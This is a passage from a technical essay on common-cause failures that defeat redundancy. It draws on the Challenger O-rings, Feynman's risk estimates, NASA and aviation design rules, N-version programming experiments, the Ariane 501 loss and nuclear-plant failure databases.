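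McDonnell Douglas, the manufacturer, remedied the coupling cheaply by adding a valve that could shut off the tail section of one hydraulic system and keep fluid in the rest of it. A fourth hydraulic system would have had to run to the same tail, where the same damage could have disabled it too. On Flight 232, an off-duty instructor travelling as a passenger provided an unplanned backup by steering with the throttles of the two wing engines, and 184 of the 296 people on board survived the crash landing at Sioux City, Iowa.

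### A backup seal on the same joint

The Space Shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters were stacks of steel segments. Each joint between segments had a primary O-ring to hold in the burning gas and a secondary O-ring in case the first failed. On 28 January 1986 both O-rings in one joint of the right booster failed, destroying the Shuttle Challenger and killing its crew of seven.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which reported later that year, found that the original design had used two different seals, one against the face of the joint and the other against its bore. Thiokol, which built the boosters, had preferred this diversity to two bore seals for the sound reason that the two types depended on different manufacturing tolerances and behaved differently during assembly. But the face seal needed tapered pins that were liable to pop out at ignition, and two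 bore seals made the rocket much easier to assemble on its side for tests. Thiokol therefore adopted two bore seals, with NASA's agreement.

In 1977 engineers filled a booster case with water at about one and a half times its working pressure. The joint bent open by up to 0.052 inches at the primary ring, though they had expected pressure to close it. The same movement could lift the secondary ring off its seat. That October Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, said that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. He also drafted two protest memos, which his branch chief signed.

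NASA nevertheless listed the joint in 1980 as "1R", its code for a part that had a backup but whose total failure could destroy the vehicle. In the same entry, NASA wrote that nobody could verify the backup once pressure passed about 40% of its expected maximum. After further tests, Marshall removed the "R" in December 1982. The joint then officially had no redundant seal, but NASA kept flying the shuttle for three more years without redesigning it.

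In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, described a near-failure to his vice-president in the memo *SRM O-Ring Erosion/Potential Failure Criticality*. On one shuttle flight, the primary O-ring in a booster's nozzle joint had never sealed, and hot gas had eroded the secondary ring. If the same thing happened in a joint between booster segments, he wrote, whether the joint held would be a "jump ball", or a toss-up. The night before Challenger's launch, according to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, Thiokol's engineers warned that the expected cold could harden the rings and cause a disaster. Thiokol executives and Marshall managers rejected a delay.

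Two coupling factors affected both the primary and secondary O-rings in Challenger's booster joint. The joint opened under pressure, widening the gap the rings had to seal, and the cold made the rubber used in both rings slower to spring back into that gap. NASA's paperwork gave no probability that the secondary ring would fail if the primary did. Estimating it would have required the joint rotation tests, and the result would have been far higher than the small number implied by the word "redundant".

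### What the Shuttle estimates were based on

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, wrote in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to its report, that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle on a given flight ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. At the lower risk, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one.

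He found the same spread for the three liquid-fuel main engines alone.

| Who estimated the risk from the main engines | Chance of failure per mission |
|---|---|
| An independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| NASA's engineers at Marshall | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

Dependence explains little of this gap, unlike the error in General Electric's one in 400 trillion, which came from assuming independence. The engineers were mostly counting failures. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had found that 121 of nearly 2,900 solid rockets had failed, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that very careful selection and inspection might achieve slightly better than 1 in 100. A Shuttle needed both of its boosters, so he doubled the figure. Whatever the dependence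 between the boosters, doubling the failure rate for one cannot understate the risk that at least one fails.

He used a similar argument for the main engines. They had suffered about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running, only three of them in the second half. He guessed that there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. Each engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so that is a 1 in 500 chance per engine on each mission, not counting the problems that engineers already knew about but had not solved.

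As far as Feynman could tell, management had not reached its number by multiplying the failure rates of redundant parts. In a 1985 safety analysis, NASA argued that because the Shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0", and contrasted "numerical probability usage" with engineering judgment. Managers also treated each safe flight as evidence that known damage was acceptable. On one flight, hot gas had burned a third of the way through the radius of an O-ring. Because a ring in a test had failed only when cut through a full radius, officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, because the designer meant the beam not to crack at all.

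Challenger was lost on the 25th Shuttle flight. The chance of at least one loss in 25 flights is 22% if the risk per flight is 1 in 100, and 0.025% if it is 1 in 100,000. NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights before retiring the fleet in 2011, a rate of about 1 in 68.

### Risk assessment returns to NASA

NASA had used a fault tree for Apollo, but by the 1980s the nuclear industry was developing such methods while NASA's managers relied on judgment. According to Stott and colleagues, NASA returned to probabilistic risk assessment after the Challenger accident. It readopted fault trees, which it had helped to popularise, and adopted the event trees and common-cause models that nuclear analysts had since added. It applied these methods to the Shuttle, the International Space Station and later the Constellation programme, whose rules required alpha factors calculated from "relevant failure history".

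Data on dependent failures in spacecraft were hard to find because most spacecraft never return, so engineers can seldom examine what broke. The Shuttle orbiter was an exception, and NASA thoroughly analysed its many in-flight anomalies after each landing. *Dependent-failures in spacecraft* (Rutledge and Mosleh, 1995) used these records to study dependent failures. It revised the existing classifications of root causes, coupling factors and defences to suit spacecraft, and derived parameters for common-cause models and guidelines for designers. Most of the anomalies did no serious harm, so the records offered many more cases than vehicle losses, of which the Shuttle programme had had only one by 1995.

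### How many copies are worth carrying

NASA's traditional rule was that if a part's failure could kill the crew, designers had to add a second, or sometimes a third. Anderson, Stott and colleagues tested that rule in *Factors which Limit the Value of Additional Redundancy* (2008) on Ares I, the rocket that was to launch crews for the Constellation program.

The first example is an invented valve that opens on 95% of demands. Two in parallel, either of which can pass the fluid, both fail to open on 0.25% of demands if they are independent. With a beta factor of 3.09%, taken from nuclear data, the figure is 0.39%. A valve that opens at the wrong moment may also be dangerous. In that case the rule requires two more valves, one in series on each branch, so that if one valve opens by mistake, the other can keep the branch shut. Fluid now flows only if both valves on at least one branch open.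 The four-valve arrangement fails to pass fluid on 1.05% of demands, nearly three times as often as the pair, and weighs twice as much.

Designers of the space station had already met this problem. They planned to pipe carbon dioxide to each equipment rack to put out fires. Since the gas could also suffocate the crew, the rule required four valves per rack, and NASA eventually chose a portable extinguisher and a port in the front of the rack. On Ares I, Anderson and colleagues found that a single three-way valve would control the supply of propellant more reliably than a planned arrangement of eight two-way valves. It would not have tolerated any fault, so it broke the rule while lowering the total risk. (Another arrangement with fewer valves did better than both.)

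Common causes mattered most for the avionics (the rocket's computers and flight electronics). The first design had four parallel strings of equipment and could survive two faults, while the alternative had three strings and could survive one. If 10% of failures had a shared cause, the three-string design would lose about one mission in 7,200. At 2.5%, the figure NASA's Shuttle analysts used for electronics, it would lose about one in 15,000. Meeting the target of one in 20,000 would require reducing the share to around 1%, which the team thought might be unachievable, since even 2.5% had taken decades of development.

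Extending a straight line through those three points to zero common causes gives an avionics risk of about one in 23,000. On that estimate, shared failures would make up about two thirds of the avionics risk at 10%, but only a third at 2.5%. NASA had allotted the rest of the rocket a risk of one in 500, and adding avionics that fail once in 15,000 missions raises the total to about one in 484. A fourth string could at best have brought that back to one in 500, so the programme approved the lighter design.

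*How Much Redundancy is too Much Redundancy?* (Harden, 2017) calculates the value of having up to eight communication lines between a spacecraft's computer and a remote terminal. Each line fails once in a thousand missions, and one working line is enough.

| Lines | Chance that all fail, if independent | Harden's result with common causes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 1 in 14,300 |
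| 3 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 24,300 |
| 4 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 39,700 |
| 6 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 76,900 |
| 8 | 1 in 10²⁴ | 1 in 233,200 |

The second line removes 93% of the original risk, and each line after the fourth removes less than 1% of it. Harden concludes that going beyond four brings only slight gains. The gains are slight as a share of the original risk, but eight lines fail about one-sixth as often as four. That reduction would be worthwhile if the extra lines added no weight and the consequences of failure were bad enough.

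The improvement from the later lines is also the least certain part of the table. With a simple beta factor, the risk would level off after the second or third line. Harden's figures keep falling because he used alpha factors for complete failure, which drop from 6.9% in a group of two to 0.4% in a group of eight. He also multiplied these factors directly by the failure rate of one line. Stott and colleagues had advised NASA against this formula, which is for staggered tests. The formula for non-staggered tests would nearly double the risk for two lines and could multiply it by up to eight for eight lines. Going from two lines to eight would then reduce the risk by a factor of roughly four or five, compared with sixteen in Harden's table.

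Jones (2025), in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, advises stopping even earlier, at two or three identical units, assuming that, as is typical, one tenth of component failures have a common cause. He also points out that a highly redundant system rarely fails unless all its units fail, so the complete failures that do occur usually have a common cause, even when nine in ten component failures are independent.

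### Borrowed nuclear data

Harden took his alpha factors from nuclear plants because there were too few data on launches. Another NASA study, *Common Cause Failure Modeling* (Hark, Britton and colleagues, 2016), gives the same reason and adds that failure databases sometimes do not separate shared failures from independent ones. Hark and colleagues therefore calculated a range of answers for a system that needs only one of its two components to work. They plotted the system's probability of failure as a curved surface over the component failure rate and the beta factor.

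The standard beta-factor formula shows why a designer would want such a surface. If each component fails once in a thousand missions, raising β from 1% to 10% makes the pair fail about nine times as often. If each fails once in ten missions, the increase is only 1.7 times. An engineer with unreliable parts can therefore use a rough estimate of β and concentrate on improving the parts. An engineer with very reliable parts needs an accurate estimate, but is the least likely to have seen enough failures to make one.

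NASA's choice of data makes a meaningful difference to the estimated risk of common-cause failure. The Shuttle electronics figure is 2.5%, and the generic nuclear beta factor in the Ares I valve example is 3.09%. Harden's 6.9% for a pair is a share of failure events, equivalent to a beta factor of about 13% if crews test the pair together. For two components that each fail once in a thousand missions, the risk of losing both to a shared cause is one in 40,000 at 2.5% and about one in 7,800 at 13%.

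The borrowed values may be too high or too low for rockets, and it is difficult to tell which. A standby pump in a nuclear plant may corrode unnoticed while it sits idle for weeks, which is unlikely to happen to a flight computer during ascent. But a rocket shakes all its computers at once, and it doesn't go through years of routine tests that could expose a bad batch of parts. Stott and colleagues list differences in hardware, maintenance, procedures and testing even among the nuclear plants whose records go into the generic factors. The borrowed factors are good enough to show that a fifth string is not worth adding, but they give much weaker support to a claim that a particular rocket will fail once in 15,000 flights rather than once in 5,000.

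### Checking independence before an aircraft flies

Aircraft makers face a stricter numerical standard. Regulators generally look for a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour for any failure that would probably destroy a large airliner. Manufacturers cannot demonstrate this by testing, because one aircraft would take over 100,000 years of continuous flight to accumulate a billion hours. Instead, they calculate the probability by multiplying the failure probabilities of individual parts in a fault tree, so the result depends on those parts failing independently. Regulators therefore also require that no single failure be catastrophic, however improbable.

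To check independence, the industry uses a set of methods that SAE International, a standards body, published in 1996 as ARP4761. They divide the search for common causes into three kinds of analysis:

- Zonal analysis covers one region of the aircraft at a time, and asks what each item installed there could do to its neighbours, for example by leaking or overheating.
- Particular risks analysis follows a specific outside event, such as a bird strike, a burst tyre or a fragment of an engine disc, through every system in its path.
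- Common mode analysis takes the failures that the fault tree joins with AND, and looks for a shared design, part, manufacturing process or maintenance task that could cause them together.

The first two could have found the problem with the pipes in the DC-10's tail, and the third could have found the one with the chip detectors on the L-1011. All three are meant to find a specific coupling early enough for the designer to remove it or, failing that, include it in the fault tree, and none produces a beta factor.

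In its 1997 guidance, the FAA asks designers to assume that a third of a burst engine disc flies out with unlimited energy, and to arrange the aircraft so that this has no more than a one in 20 chance of causing a catastrophe. The limit is on the probability of catastrophe given a burst, so it applies however rare the engine's makers believe bursts to be. After United 232, it was hard to defend relying only on bursts being improbable.

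Anderson and colleagues recommend separation and diversity for rockets as well, and making every unit tougher. They also say that dissimilar parts add complexity and new ways to fail. Wetherholt, Heimann and Anderson (2011) warn in *Common Cause Failure Modes* that even dissimilar systems can fail from the same cause.

Long flights over oceans by aircraft with only two engines depend most directly on these defences. The FAA began to allow such flights up to 120 minutes from the nearest suitable airport in 1985, and up to 180 minutes in 1988. For the longer limit it expects a fleet to have no more than about 0.02 engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, less than a tenth of Eastern's rate in 1982. On an eight-hour flight at that rate, the chance that one engine fails and the other then fails independently within three hours is

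(2 × 8 × 0.00002) × (3 × 0.00002) ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁸

or about one in 50 million. If 1% of shutdowns came from a cause that stops both engines, the chance would be one in 600,000, about eighty times higher. Better engines alone cannot make these flights safe enough unless airlines also keep the shared fraction very small.

American rules therefore restrict dual maintenance. An airline may not normally do the same work on both engines during one visit if a mistake could make them fail. If it cannot avoid this, it must use a different technician for each engine or have a second qualified person supervise directly. Either way, it must test the work afterwards. Flight 855 suggests that the separate visits and the test matter more than the second technician. Eastern had used two technicians, and both made the same mistake on the same night. If they had changed one detector per night, the first leak would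 probably have disabled one engine and revealed the fault before they reached the others.

Double engine failures on twin-engine airliners have been rare, and some of the best-known had causes that this rule could not fully address. In 2001 an Air Transat Airbus lost both engines over the Atlantic after a badly fitted part on one of them wore through a fuel line. The crew, trying to correct an imbalance between the tanks, fed fuel from the good side into the leak, and then glided to the Azores. In 2008 ice in the fuel system restricted the flow to both engines of a British Airways Boeing 777 just short of the runway at Heathrow. A year later geese disabled both engines of a US Airways Airbus, which landed on the Hudson River. Everyone on all three aircraft survived. Servicing the engines on different days would have kept a mistake like the one on the Air Transat engine from being made on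 both at once, but the mistake on one engine still disabled the other through the shared fuel supply. The engines on a twin are also normally the same model with the same control software, so a design flaw would be present in both however the airline scheduled maintenance.

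## Independently written software that fails together

Running copies of one program on several computers protects against a computer breaking down, but does little about a mistake in the program, because every copy contains it. In 1977 Algirdas Avizienis and Liming Chen of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from one specification without consulting one another. All N versions then run on the same inputs, and the system acts on the majority answer.

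Advocates of this approach hoped that separate teams would make different mistakes. If three versions each fail on one input in a thousand, and fail independently, two or more of them will fail together on about three inputs in a million. Some advocates thought this would let developers test each version less thoroughly, and one suggested buying programs by mail order from hobbyists.

By the mid-1980s, two separately written programs controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310, and Swedish State Railways used another such pair to control signals around Gothenburg. If the programs disagreed, the aircraft's system disconnected and the railway's signals turned red. Because both systems had a safe response to disagreement, the main danger was that both programs in a pair would make the same error. A computer that has to keep steering an aircraft can't respond to disagreement by disconnecting.

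### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They suspected that people who work alone on a hard problem still tend to make mistakes in the same places. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. An earlier experiment had exposed the ambiguities in the specification. The students could not discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated tests, so that the tests would not remove the same mistakes from every program.

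Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted 28th program. They counted a failure if any of 241 results differed. They estimated that the million inputs represented about twenty years of operation.

The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, the average version failed on 0.07% of inputs, and the worst failed on just under 1%. But they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The last column of this table is calculated from the versions' individual failure rates.

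| Versions failing on the same input | Inputs observed | Inputs expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more | 1,255 | 127 |
| Three or more | 704 | 0.45 |
| Four or more | 361 | 0.001 |

Two inputs each caused eight versions to fail. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independent failures at the 99% confidence level. Their test statistic was 100.5, far above the 2.33 needed for that level, so the 99% figure understates the strength of the evidence.

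Shared teaching does not explain the result, since the common faults analysed all involved programs from both universities. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group also shared several faults with others. About half of all the faults appeared in two or more programs. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. This oversight caused one version to fail 231 times and a second version to fail 37 times, and the first version also failed on each of those 37 inputs.

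Voting would still have helped, but much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently. The published counts are enough to calculate how a majority vote would have performed, averaged over all 2,925 possible groups of three versions. The average group fails on about 37 inputs per million, against 702 for the average single version, so voting cuts the failure rate by a factor of about 19. Under independence, the groups would have failed on about one input per million, a reduction by a factor of more than 600.

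### The dispute with UCLA

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, attacked the experiment for several years. They said Knight and Leveson had tested a casual classroom exercise, not N-version programming as UCLA practised it, with strict development standards and thorough testing. They also thought the problem was too small to allow much diversity. In a later UCLA study, paid two-person teams wrote six versions in six programming languages. Of the 82 faults removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

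In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The later UCLA study published no failure rates, so it had not tested independence. Counting identical faults could not replace that test, because different faults in unrelated parts of two programs can make both fail on the same input. They also pointed out that UCLA's specification was 64 pages long and dictated many of the algorithms, which made the designs nearly the same. The UCLA team had looked for faults partly by comparing the versions with one another, which cannot reveal a mistake that all of them share.

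Joseph's better objection was that Knight and Leveson counted a vote as failed whenever most versions were wrong, even if their wrong answers differed and the voter could have detected the disagreement. They replied that a system that gives no answer has also failed. That is right for an interceptor or a flight computer, but for the Gothenburg signals, detecting a disagreement was a success.

The best evidence on the main question came from a NASA study led by Dave Eckhardt, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. Kelly took part in it, and Knight and Leveson said its development method was close to UCLA's. Programmers at four universities wrote 20 versions, and these also did not fail independently. The critics may still have been right that a stricter process would reduce the dependence, but they had no experiment to show it. Neither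 side had tested professional programmers. Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence had failed for one problem, and advised against relying on it where lives were at stake.

### Why teams that never meet fail together

A theory published the year before the experiment explains the result without assuming that anyone copied. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) considered the population of programs that programmers might write for a given specification. The proportion of those programs that fail on input x, written θ(x), measures how hard that input is to get right.

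Now pick two programs from the population at random, with no contact between their authors. On a particular input x, they fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². But a real system does not know which input will come next, so the probability that matters is the average of θ(x)² over all inputs, weighted by how often each one occurs. Writing E for an average and Var for a variance,

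P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

The first term is the product of the two failure rates. The second term cannot be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose 1% of inputs have a θ of 0.1 and the rest are so easy that nobody gets them wrong. Then:

1. A random version fails with probability 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001.
2. Under independence, two versions both fail with probability 0.001² = 10⁻⁶.
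3. In fact both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.1² = 10⁻⁴, a hundred times higher.

If the first version fails, the input must be one of the hard ones, on which the second version fails one time in ten instead of one in a thousand. A hard input works like the shock in the binomial failure rate model, with θ in place of p. Isolating the teams removes some coupling factors, such as shared code and conversation, but not the difficulty of the problem itself.

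Knight and Leveson's counts fit this pattern. A version picked at random failed on 0.07% of all inputs, but on about 1.8% of the inputs on which another version had failed. For a pair, that corresponds to a beta factor of about 2%, which would be a good figure for pumps. Here it makes joint failures about 25 times as frequent as independence would predict, because each program failed so rarely.

Adding versions keeps reducing the chance that all of them fail as long as θ is small on every input. In the worked case, a third version would cut that chance by another factor of ten. If the specification is wrong about some input, though, θ is 1 there and every version fails, so adding versions cannot reduce the failure probability below a floor, as in the beta-factor model. Majority voting can even make failure more likely. On an input that 60% of programmers get wrong, the chance of failure is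 60% for a single version, 65% for a vote of three and 68% for a vote of five.

Eckhardt and Lee had no measurements of θ, so they tried distributions they considered plausible. In one, about 99% of inputs were easy and no input made more than a tenth of programs fail. Under their model, it took seventeen versions to bring the failure probability below one in a billion, compared with five if versions failed independently.

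Nobody can measure θ for a new project, because that would take a large number of versions of the same program. The formula also gives an average over possible pairs of programs, and a particular pair may do much better or much worse than average. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, conclude that two versions that each fail once in a thousand demands do not justify a claim of one in a million for the pair, so the pair itself has to be measured.

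### Making the teams differ on purpose

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all teams draw their programs from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption. If the developers of version A must use one programming language and set of tests, and those of version B another, different inputs may be hard for each. With separate difficulty functions θ_A and θ_B,

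P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, in which case the two versions fail together less often than independent ones would.

In the worked case, each method has its own 1% of hard inputs. If these coincide completely, both versions fail with probability 10⁻⁴, as before. If half of them coincide, the probability is 5 × 10⁻⁵, and if none do, it is zero. The methods do as well as independence only if they share no more than one hard input in a hundred. Using different methods therefore helps even when their hard inputs overlap a good deal, but nobody could confirm that the overlap is small enough to match the product rule without knowing which inputs are hard. Littlewood and Miller calculated a positive correlation from the Knight and Leveson data and found a negative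 one in another experiment, which Littlewood and colleagues call rather contrived.

A manager also has to consider how good each method is. If B differs from A but produces much less reliable programs, two A versions may fail together less often than one A version and one B version. With majority voting among three versions, using different methods can make the system less reliable.

Airbus and Boeing came to opposite conclusions about using deliberately different software in flight controls. Airbus used it in the A320, although regulators did not rely on it when they certified the aircraft. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted conversation between software and system engineers, which helps to catch errors in the requirements. Such errors would otherwise affect every version. Both aircraft used more than one type of processor.

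Cost has been the other obstacle. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) describes new experiments now that language models can write extra versions cheaply, though the models may share errors too.

### The same program in both units

The first Ariane 5 rocket took off from French Guiana on 4 June 1996, veered off course after about 37 seconds and destroyed itself. It carried two inertial reference units, one active and one running as a backup, to measure its position and motion. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the units had identical hardware and software, and both shut down for the same reason. The backup shut down one 72-millisecond data cycle before the active unit, so the main computer had nothing to switch to.

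The fault was in a routine that aligned the units before launch. It had no use after lift-off, but engineers had kept it running for about 40 seconds of flight because Ariane 4 had once needed that. The routine converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the number did not fit. Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause such an error and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to limit processor load, reasoning that physical limits or wide margins made an overflow impossible.

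The rocket could have survived an error in a useless routine. But the specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any such error, on the assumption that its hardware had broken and the backup was healthy. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer interpreted as flight data, and the engine nozzles swung to their limits. The Board attributed the shutdown rule to the Ariane programme's habit of guarding only against random failures. The rule makes sense when one of two units has a broken part, but here the hardware in both units worked and both ran the same bad line of code, so the rule shut them both down.

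For these inputs the beta factor was 1. A separately written backup might have saved the rocket if its programmers had protected that conversion or left out the routine. But they would probably have worked from the same specification, which omitted Ariane 5's trajectory and required the shutdown. A ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight data would have exposed the problem at far less cost than writing a second program.

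Identical copies sometimes survive a software fault if they are not doing exactly the same thing at the same moment. Littlewood and colleagues cite a study of Tandem computers, which ran two loosely synchronised copies of their software. The second copy carried on after 82% of software-caused failures, because many faults appear only in a particular internal state. Ariane's two units were measuring the same flight with the same program, and both failed. Long service does not rule out a shared failure either. In 2020 all three primary flight-control computers of an Airbus A330 failed almost together as it landed in Taipei, after the software had completed more than 8.7 million flights without this problem.

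### Digital controls in nuclear plants

Nuclear plants have been replacing analog controls with processors and software, and analysts now distinguish two ways these can defeat redundancy. Liu, Ma and Lane (2026), in *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants*, call them internal and external common-cause failure. An internal failure disables redundant digital trains that do the same job, as happened on Ariane. An external failure starts in the digital equipment and disables several things that depend on it, such as pumps in different systems or the displays operators rely on.

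Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* that the external kind is not a common-cause failure in the traditional sense. It is a functional dependence, like a power supply shared by two pumps, so it belongs in the fault tree rather than in a beta factor.

The distinction is less clear when two cooling systems have separate controllers that run the same software. A fault tree that shows only two separate controllers would omit this dependence, so the analyst must also add an event for the shared software.

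American regulators long avoided estimating the probability of such events. Under a 1993 policy, the NRC required applicants to assume that a common failure had occurred in the digital system, in effect setting β to 1, and to analyse each accident on that basis. If the failure could disable a safety function, the plant needed a different means of performing either that function or another that would provide adequate protection.

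In May 2023 the commissioners approved a more flexible policy, according to the NRC's *Digital Instrumentation and Controls (I&C)*. Applicants must still analyse each postulated common-cause failure, but may now use risk estimates to justify how much diversity they provide. The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) guides its reviewers on hidden design defects under the new policy. The NRC (2025) proposed adopting a 2018 engineering standard for safety systems, but without part of the standard's guidance on common-cause failure. In March 2026 the agency released two draft volumes on common-cause hazards in digital controls.

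The flexible policy makes it more useful to know the probability of shared software failure, but the operating data are not yet good enough to estimate it well. Liu and colleagues found 43 digital failures among 1,580 safety-significant event reports from American plants between 2016 and 2023. Twenty involved software, and 19 of the 43 led to an unexpected reactor shutdown. A broader industry database contained 636 likely digital failures since 1997, of which 178 involved software, but nobody had recorded the cause of 109 of those. The records also seldom show how many devices of each type were in use or how often plants called on them. Without those numbers, an analyst cannot calculate a failure rate. Liu and colleagues suggest using deliberately pessimistic values in the meantime to see how much they would matter.

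Engineers can also estimate how often a system fails by testing the finished system, which avoids multiplying the failure probabilities of its parts. To be 99% confident that it fails no more than once in a thousand demands, they need about 4,600 test demands in a row without a failure. For one in ten thousand, they need 46,000. Engineers at Sizewell B in England completed this kind of test on the reactor's software-based protection system. But the test demands have to resemble the real ones. Ariane's inertial units could have passed 46,000 tests on Ariane 4 trajectories and still have failed together on their first Ariane 5 flight.

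## What plant operating records show, 1980 to 2026

Analysts use operating records to estimate how often a plant's emergency pumps and generators fail together, because nobody can test them 46,000 times. Those records contain many single failures but few shared ones. NRC's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (1988) mentions a review of 2,654 events at American plants from 1972 to 1981, of which 113 had a common cause. No single plant has enough shared failures to estimate its own common-cause factors, so analysts pool records from many plants, and sometimes from many countries.

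### How the databases are built

Idaho National Laboratory (INL) maintains the American database for the NRC. It goes back to 1980 and draws on the reports that plants send the NRC after significant events and on two industry collections of equipment failures, one ending in 1996 and the other starting in 1997. Two analysts review each event, a risk analyst compares the results with experience, and outside experts, usually from an industry group, review them again (Ma, Atwood and Schroeder, 2021, *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors*).

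Nine countries that operate 202 reactors, nearly half the world's total, also pool their records in the International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE), which began in 1994. Countries have an incentive to contribute, because one that submits its complete record for one type of equipment over some period gets all the others' records for the same equipment and period, however few plants it has (Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, 2026, *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project*).

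The ICDE counts an event if a shared cause impaired two or more components within about two inspection periods. Impaired components need not have failed. A pump that delivers slightly less than its full flow counts as degraded, and one with an oil leak that would eventually stop it counts as having an incipient failure. Of the 2,197 events in the database, 173 disabled every component in the group, and 267 disabled at least two but not all. By these definitions, the other 80% were mostly warnings, with at most one component disabled.

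*General Insights from Analysis of Common-Cause Failure Data*, an Idaho National Laboratory report on American plant records from 1980 to 2007, finds that common-cause events most commonly came to light when a test or inspection revealed a defect in one component and staff then found the same defect in its partner. The vast majority of the events it covers did not involve several components failing in a real emergency.

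The ICDE also records how long countries have observed each group of components, so it is possible to calculate how often whole groups fail.

| Component | Events | Complete failures of the group | Years of observing one group per complete failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel generators | 394 | 36 | 200 |
| Safety and relief valves | 306 | 22 | 790 |
| Centrifugal pumps | 460 | 48 | 840 |
| Check valves | 124 | 15 | 1,700 |
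| Motor-operated valves | 200 | 10 | 3,200 |
| All types in the database | 2,197 | 173 | 1,200 |

Groups of diesel generators failed completely about sixteen times as often as groups of motor-operated valves. Generators may also fail more often individually, and the groups differ in size, so this does not show that generators are more strongly coupled. Reporting also differs by country, and Chatri and colleagues warn that a minor impairment may be reportable in one and not in another.

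The mix of causes is different for complete failures. In the American data, human error caused 17% of all common-cause events but 36% of the complete ones. In one case, staff drained the fuel tanks of all the emergency generators at once to check the fuel's chemistry. Faults inside the components, such as wear, caused 45% of all events but only 24% of the complete ones. Wear is unlikely to disable two pumps on the same day, but a person following one procedure can.

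### How much the coding leaves to judgement

American analysts must assign each event one cause from a list of sixteen. In a 2026 review for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the American power industry's research body, Wishart and colleagues use an example from the coding manual to show why this is hard. A pump fails because its control cabinet is damp. Steam had leaked into the room, and the moisture got into the cabinet only because maintenance staff had not sealed its door properly. The analyst could blame the environment, the maintenance or whatever caused the leak. Analysts usually record the condition closest to the failure, which here is the humidity.

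The database has one record for each shared event and one for each component that failed in it, and these records sometimes conflict. For example, analysts attributed one event to a manufacturing error but one of its three component failures to wear. Two counts of the events from 1997 to 2020 also differ, at 434 and 405.

The European Community's research centre at Ispra, in Italy, tested how much such judgements matter. In 1984 and 1985, ten teams from eight countries analysed the same emergency feedwater system at the Grohnde reactor in West Germany. The organisers fixed the system's boundaries, the definition of success and the analysis of independent failures, but let each team choose how to treat common causes. Each team also interpreted the same set of American event reports.

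According to the NRC, most of the variation analysts introduced came from the qualitative stage, when they decided which components might fail together and why, rather than from their choice of formula. Collecting and interpreting data caused the greatest uncertainty.

Shared failures are so rare that the classification of a single report can change the estimate substantially. Suppose two teams read forty reports about paired pumps. They agree that 38 are single failures and one is a double failure. In the last report, one pump failed and the other was degraded. If one team counts this as a tenth of a double failure, it estimates α₂ at 2.75%, while a team that counts it as a whole one estimates 5%.

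### Factors that fell without the plants changing

A contractor's report, *Benchmark exercise of the European Community on common cause failure* (1986), warned that applying data to a system with a different degree of redundancy can produce extremely pessimistic results. This later happened with the American database, where the original guidance for converting records from pairs to larger groups suggested a maximum of 0.85 for the chance that the same cause would have disabled each extra component. In 2003 analysts decided that this was much too cautious and lowered it to 0.5. For a group of eight, the maximum chance that all six extra components would have been disabled falls from 0.85⁶, or 38%, to 0.5⁶, or 1.6%.

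The generic alpha factors, which cover many types of equipment, changed accordingly.

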